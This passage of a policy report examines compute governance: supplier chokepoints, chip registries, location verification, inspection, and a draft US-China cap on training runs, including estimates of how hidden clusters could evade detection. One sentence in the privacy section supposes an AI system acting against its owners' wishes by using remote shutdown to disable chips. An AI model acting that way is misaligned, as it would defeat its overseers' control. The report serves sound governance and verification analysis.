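The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave the best-known account of this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to develop a few hubs that most connections pass through, because newcomers want to join where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it to gather information, which they call the panopticon effect, or to cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

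Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the Belgian service that banks use to send payment instructions across borders. The United States used SWIFT's data to trace terrorist financing, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. Farrell and Newman expect states that have been targeted, or fear they will be, to withdraw from the network, turn its connections against the stronger side, or try to reshape it. Russia started building its own payment messaging system in 2014, after Western politicians proposed cutting it off from SWIFT.

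China's behaviour matches this well. It is developing its own lithography machines and using rare earths as a chokepoint against Western companies, and the licence applications it receives give it the kind of information that Farrell and Newman describe. Their account also implies a loss that sales figures don't measure. ASML knows where its machines are and how they are running. If Chinese factories replace them, Western governments lose that information as well as the power to cut off supply.

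ASML's hold on Chinese factories may look secure for many years and then weaken quickly once a Chinese EUV machine is reliable enough. A working machine is extremely hard to build, but China would not have to persuade anyone else to use it. SWIFT is protected instead by the number of banks that use it, since software for sending payment messages is fairly easy to write but a rival service is of little use until many banks join.

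### Uranium and centrifuges

Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium in an appendix. Enriched uranium can be weighed by inspectors, takes great effort to produce, and can fuel a power station or a bomb. Similarly, inspectors can count AI chips, few factories can make them, and they have both harmless and dangerous uses.

In this comparison, lithography machines correspond to the centrifuges that enrich uranium. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp examined the development of centrifuges in twenty countries. He concluded that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or any material that export controls could withhold. A plant that uses such centrifuges is also very hard to detect. Kemp therefore wanted governments to rely less on withholding the technology and pay more attention to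 why states seek nuclear weapons.

An EUV machine is much harder to build than a basic centrifuge, and no country has built a production machine without suppliers in several other countries. A factory that uses one is also too large to hide easily. The nuclear record is mixed, since Libya bought centrifuge parts from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan but gave up in 2003 without getting an enrichment plant running.

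Uranium and computing power also differ in how much a country needs. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. That amount doesn't change from year to year, so a state with slow centrifuges eventually reaches it. But a country with slow chip production may never catch up with the AI frontier, because the leaders keep advancing. Kemp's warning therefore matters less for a policy of staying ahead than for one that aims to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach. SMIC's chips show how the second kind of policy can fail, because SMIC makes them with older machines that its customers' foreign competitors no longer need for their finest layers.

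The comparison between AI chips and highly enriched uranium is weaker for everyday enforcement. Very few organisations have a legitimate use for the uranium, while millions of AI chips go to ordinary companies each year. Governments cannot guard every chip as they guard bomb material.

### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the Soviet navy

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom. It was not based on a treaty, and each member enforced the rules at home.

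Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half-owned by Toshiba, sent the Soviet Union eight large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, supplied the controllers. The export papers described the milling machines as simpler models that needed no special permission. CoCom heard about the sale only at the end of 1985, from a former employee of a trading company involved in it. After the story became public in 1987, the US Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary for three years and stopped most government purchases from Toshiba itself.

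The extent of the damage was never clear. Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, although American officials blamed the machines for the change. The Soviet navy had also learned from John Walker, an American who spied for the Soviet Union, how easily the United States could track its submarines.

The case is a good precedent for how controls fail. Two companies in allied countries evaded them with false paperwork, and their governments did not notice for years. A few machines can also matter a great deal in lithography. But several companies made advanced milling machines, and a shipyard could run one for a long time without the seller's help. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and it monitors and helps maintain them, so it would be much harder for a factory to get one with false paperwork and then use it unnoticed.

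The Cold War is a weaker guide to whether controls wear out. After four decades of restrictions, the Soviet Union was still copying Western computers years late, so restricting access does not always produce a strong domestic industry. But central planning explains much of that failure. China has competitive electronics companies, a large home market and far more trade with the West than the Soviet Union had. It can pay for substitutes from commercial sales and retaliate in ways the Soviet Union could not.

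### Who should have this much power?

Controlling AI through a few suppliers gives a lot of power to whoever controls those suppliers. Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power, threats to privacy and leaks of commercial secrets among the risks of their proposals. A government could use its authority over chips to favour its own companies, punish critics abroad or keep poorer countries dependent. Large AI developers could also welcome rules that make it harder for newcomers to get compute.

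Some of this has already happened, according to people whose business the controls hurt. Evertiq's *China ‘dissatisfied’ with Dutch controls on ASML chipmaking tools* reports that in September 2024 Fouquet said the American campaign against ASML's exports had become more "economically motivated" and was getting harder to justify on national security grounds. He has an obvious interest in saying so. But the American government also let Nvidia sell powerful chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds, which is hard to explain if security was the only aim.

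One reply is that the power exists whether or not anyone uses it for governance. ASML, TSMC and Nvidia became dominant through technology and investment, and without public rules their managers decide who gets scarce machines and chips. Another is that governments can limit what they control. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small amounts of compute and non-AI chips, review the controls regularly, and use them only where waiting for harm would be unacceptable. They also discuss using compute policy to spread AI development, for example by giving more countries access to compute.

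These safeguards would protect students and small companies quite well, because they never come near the limits. They would do less for a foreign government or a large foreign company, which usually has no vote in the state that imposes the control and little chance of beating it in court. The safeguards also depend on governments restraining themselves enough to observe them.

The division of the supply chain among several countries is a stronger check, because the United States needs Dutch, Japanese, Taiwanese and South Korean cooperation and each of these governments can refuse. The MATCH Act would weaken this check by letting Washington act alone when negotiations fail. Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense* reports that on 30 November 2026 the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".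 The need for agreement also slows efforts to close gaps in the controls, as the bill's supporters complain.

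## Could the same chokepoints enforce safety rules on every developer?

The lithography controls keep EUV machines from Chinese chipmakers, no matter how the chipmakers promise to use them. A safety rule would instead let any buyer that accepts certain duties have the machines and chips.

Suppliers could enforce safety rules by setting conditions for their customers. ASML would sell and service machines only for factories that record every AI chip they make. The factories would sell chips only to buyers who disclose where the chips are, and data centres would rent chips only to developers who carry out the required safety tests. A developer that broke the rules would lose access to chips.

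Enforcing safety rules on every developer would take far more information than enforcing a ban. Sastry and colleagues point out that conventional export controls have to focus on who gets the chips, not on how recipients use them. The researchers sort the possible tools by three capacities the tools give a government. Visibility means knowing who has compute and what they do with it. Allocation means influencing who gets it, as export controls do. Enforcement means stopping or punishing people who break the rules.

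| Mechanism | Capacity | What it would detect or prevent | Who would run it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Visibility | Chips that disappear after sale | An international body, using reports from chipmakers and resellers | Proposal; nobody has settled how to mark each chip |
| Cloud reporting | Visibility | Customers who rent enough chips for a very large training run | Cloud companies and a regulator | Companies already have the billing data |
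| Location checks | Visibility | Chips that have left the approved country | Chipmakers, with government audits | Demonstrated on H100s; a US bill is close to passing |
| Approval by several parties | Enforcement | Large training runs that one of the parties rejects | Governments, auditors or an international body | Speculative if built into chips; possible on paper |
| Data-centre inspection | Visibility and enforcement | Undeclared chips and prohibited training | Foreign or international inspectors | Familiar from arms control, but needs the host's consent |

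### Registries and cloud reports

Under a registry, chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of an AI chip, so that auditors could trace a missing chip to its last known owner. Each chip would need an identifier that is hard to fake, perhaps based on tiny physical differences between chips. Sastry and colleagues are less worried about factories secretly making unregistered chips, because advanced chips are so hard to make. Inspectors could check for secret production by comparing a factory's reported output with the materials it bought.

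Chips already sold are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. A registry that starts late would have to locate the other 85%.

Cloud companies know how many chips each customer uses because they usually bill by the chip-hour. They can also partly tell what the chips are doing without reading the customer's data, since a cluster that serves the public has constant internet traffic, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored on site. If cloud companies reported this to a regulator, the regulator could set conditions on access to chips, such as requiring audit results before a large deployment. But a developer could split its work among several cloud companies, so they would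 all have to report to the same regulator. A developer with its own data centre would have to report its own use.

### Chips that report their location

A location check times how long a chip takes to reply to a signal from a server at a known place. The reply includes a cryptographic proof of the chip's identity. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, a chip in the same city can reply within a few milliseconds. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, needs at least 17 milliseconds because the signals cannot travel faster than light. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean a poor connection, so somebody has to investigate. Engineers have demonstrated the method with Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

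The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make such checks law, though it has never required this particular method. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also accepted regular inventories at the buyer's site, or certificates from American companies that keep secure control of the chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version did not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and let the Commerce Department waive some of the rules.

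In early December, the bill was in the same defence package as the MATCH Act, which Congress had not yet passed. Eastland reports that the bill would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia has now announced that it will require smaller AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its software, which can track the location of chips for government audits.

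The Chip Security Act is meant to keep computing power from America's adversaries, and a supporter praises it on those grounds in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*. A safety regulator could use the location data collected under the bill to find large groups of chips anywhere, but would still need another way to learn what the chips were computing.

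### Approval and inspection

Nuclear weapons have locks that need more than one authorised person to open them, and chips could have something similar. The chips would start a large training run only after several parties, such as a regulator, an independent auditor and a foreign government, had each signed the job with their own cryptographic key. Sastry and colleagues call this speculative and suggest that only extreme risks might justify it. Any keyholder could block a useful project. To judge the danger, keyholders would also need to know details that the developer wants to keep secret.

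A cruder approach is to make chips that can exchange data quickly with only a few others, which would make large training runs impractical. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no such chips existed.

Inspection needs no new chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using cameras to make sure nobody removes or alters the chips, checking new buildings for hidden rooms, and asking suppliers of data-centre equipment where they delivered it. Inspectors would also judge whether a company's explanations made sense. For example, they would be suspicious if a large AI company claimed to have spent $1 billion worth of compute on weather simulations.

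### A draft agreement between the United States and China

Researchers have been drafting treaties for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare cap the size of training runs, one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27.

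The lowest limit comes from researchers at MIRI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop anyone from building AI that is far more capable than humans at every mental task until they can do so safely. The main steps are:

1. Within 120 days, each country moves every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into facilities that it has declared to an international body.
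2. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP are prohibited. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both give written approval.
3. Monitors follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Factories that they cannot monitor stop making AI chips.
4. Members do not supply AI chips or the equipment for making them to countries outside the agreement.

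The limit is below the compute that DeepSeek used for V3 or V4-Flash, so it would prohibit new training runs of that size. People could keep using existing models. The 16 H100s that anyone may own without monitoring have just enough memory to run V3.

The draft would also give both sides control over the lithography chokepoint. Any transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of a council that initially consists of the United States and China. The United States could still stop SMIC from getting an EUV machine, but China could also stop an Intel factory in Arizona from getting one.

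Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They propose starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages. They also want to restrict research into more efficient training, because efficiency gains would weaken the cap.

### What it would take to break a cap

Suppose the two countries agree on a cap of C FLOP, and one of them secretly uses n chips that each perform r operations per second. The number of days it needs is:

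days = C / (n × r × 86,400)

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 can run at half its peak speed for 8-bit numbers, or about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second. One chip would then need about 11,700 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so 117 chips could do it in 100 days and 32 chips in a year. DeepSeek's chips averaged only 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second when training V3. At that speed, the same run would take 340 chips about 100 days.

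The table uses the faster speed for the lower figures and DeepSeek's speed for the higher ones. It assumes each chip needs 1 to 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the power used by other equipment.

| Cap (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | Power | Could others find the cluster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 120–340 | 0.12–0.44 megawatts | Unlikely; it fits in two to four shipping containers |
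| 10^25 | 1,200–3,400 | 1.2–4.4 megawatts | Unlikely from outside the building |
| 10^26 | 12,000–34,000 | 12–44 megawatts | Probably, unless the owner hides it well |
| 10^27 | 120,000–340,000 | 120–440 megawatts | Very probably, but not certainly |

The last column is a judgement based on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis. They find that clusters of about 10,000 H100s or more are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. Such a cluster needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a fairly small building. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones.

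This evidence is thin, and intelligence agencies may do better than published research. Countries can also hide clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the largest would be difficult to hide. A 10^26 cap is therefore near the limit of what outside observation can verify. For a 10^24 cap, the two countries would have to rely on sales records, informants and inspections to account for groups of about a hundred chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates human sources, such as spies, whistleblowers and interviews, as usable within a year.

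Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for after a thorough search of ownership records. If they were all as fast as an H100 and in one place, a training run on them could exceed even the 10^27 cap in 12 days at the faster speed. But they would need over a gigawatt of power, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, so hiding them together would be almost impossible.

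The chokepoint suppliers are most useful for keeping this hidden stock from growing. Monitors could record new AI chips as they leave TSMC's factories. If that worked, governments would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. The longer they wait to start, the more untracked chips they will have to find.

### Asking for cooperation while denying technology

Western suppliers cannot impose a cap on China by themselves, because China already makes enough chips to exceed it. By Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei's 2026 output has more than twice the processing power needed to exceed the highest cap in the table, although its chips have been hard to use for training. Enforcing a cap on every developer would require inspectors in SMIC's factories and Chinese data centres, and China would have to let them in.

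Export controls give China reasons to refuse to register its chips or admit inspectors. An honest register would include smuggled chips and could help American investigators trace the smugglers. China might also suspect that inspectors were looking for weak points in its chip industry to target with the next round of controls. An agreement would probably have to include a promise that the United States would not use the information for either purpose, and China would have to believe it.

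Supporters of denial can reply that it gives bargaining power to the United States, which can offer to lift a restriction in return for inspections. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) uses this idea to encourage countries to join an agreement. Those that sign would get technical support, while export controls would limit the others' access to the best hardware. The United States may already have made such a trade when it allowed H20 sales again during the rare earth dispute.

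The reply is plausible, but it depends on the American government being free to make the offer. A president will have less to offer if the bills in the same defence package pass. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the administration had helped word the bills but had not endorsed them.

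China also has to want what is on offer. Its government held up imports of licensed H200s, which suggests that access to older Nvidia chips would be a weak incentive. EUV machines would be a stronger offer but a riskier one, since China could keep them if it left the agreement, though it would lose ASML's service.

Location checks might reduce the conflict between denying countries chips and cooperating with them. The CAIS Action Fund, an American advocacy group, argues that the checks would let the United States approve more exports because it could detect diverted chips. This could help with countries such as Malaysia, but not with China as long as American policy is to keep the chips out altogether.

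The United States would have to accept the same limits as China. Under the MIRI draft, Chinese inspectors would work in American data centres, and Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its technological lead. They estimate that if the country paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

### Privacy and abuse

A regulator that collected training reports from every leading developer would know in detail how to build frontier models. Sastry and colleagues warn that spies would target the regulator and that its staff could take what they knew to a competitor or another country. Such leaks could spread the abilities the rules were meant to contain. Remote shutdown has a similar weakness, because a hacker, or an AI system acting against its owners' wishes, might use it to disable chips.

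The paper proposes several safeguards besides exempting small users. Nuclear inspectors already use "information barriers" to confirm that a warhead matches its description without revealing its design. Inspectors might one day use chips to confirm in the same way that a training run followed the rules. Courts could review the regulator's decisions, and the law could protect whistleblowers and require public reports. These legal safeguards would give an American company little protection against a Chinese inspector who passed on its secrets.

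As safeguards, the MIRI draft would also bar inspectors from taking away data or storage devices and have the facility log their access. But a developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to submit all its training code and let officials examine its data. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of that size costs roughly $6,000 to $16,000, which many universities and small companies can afford. A high cap could leave such users alone, as Sastry and colleagues want, but a cap low enough to account for better training methods would cover them and would also be the hardest to verify.
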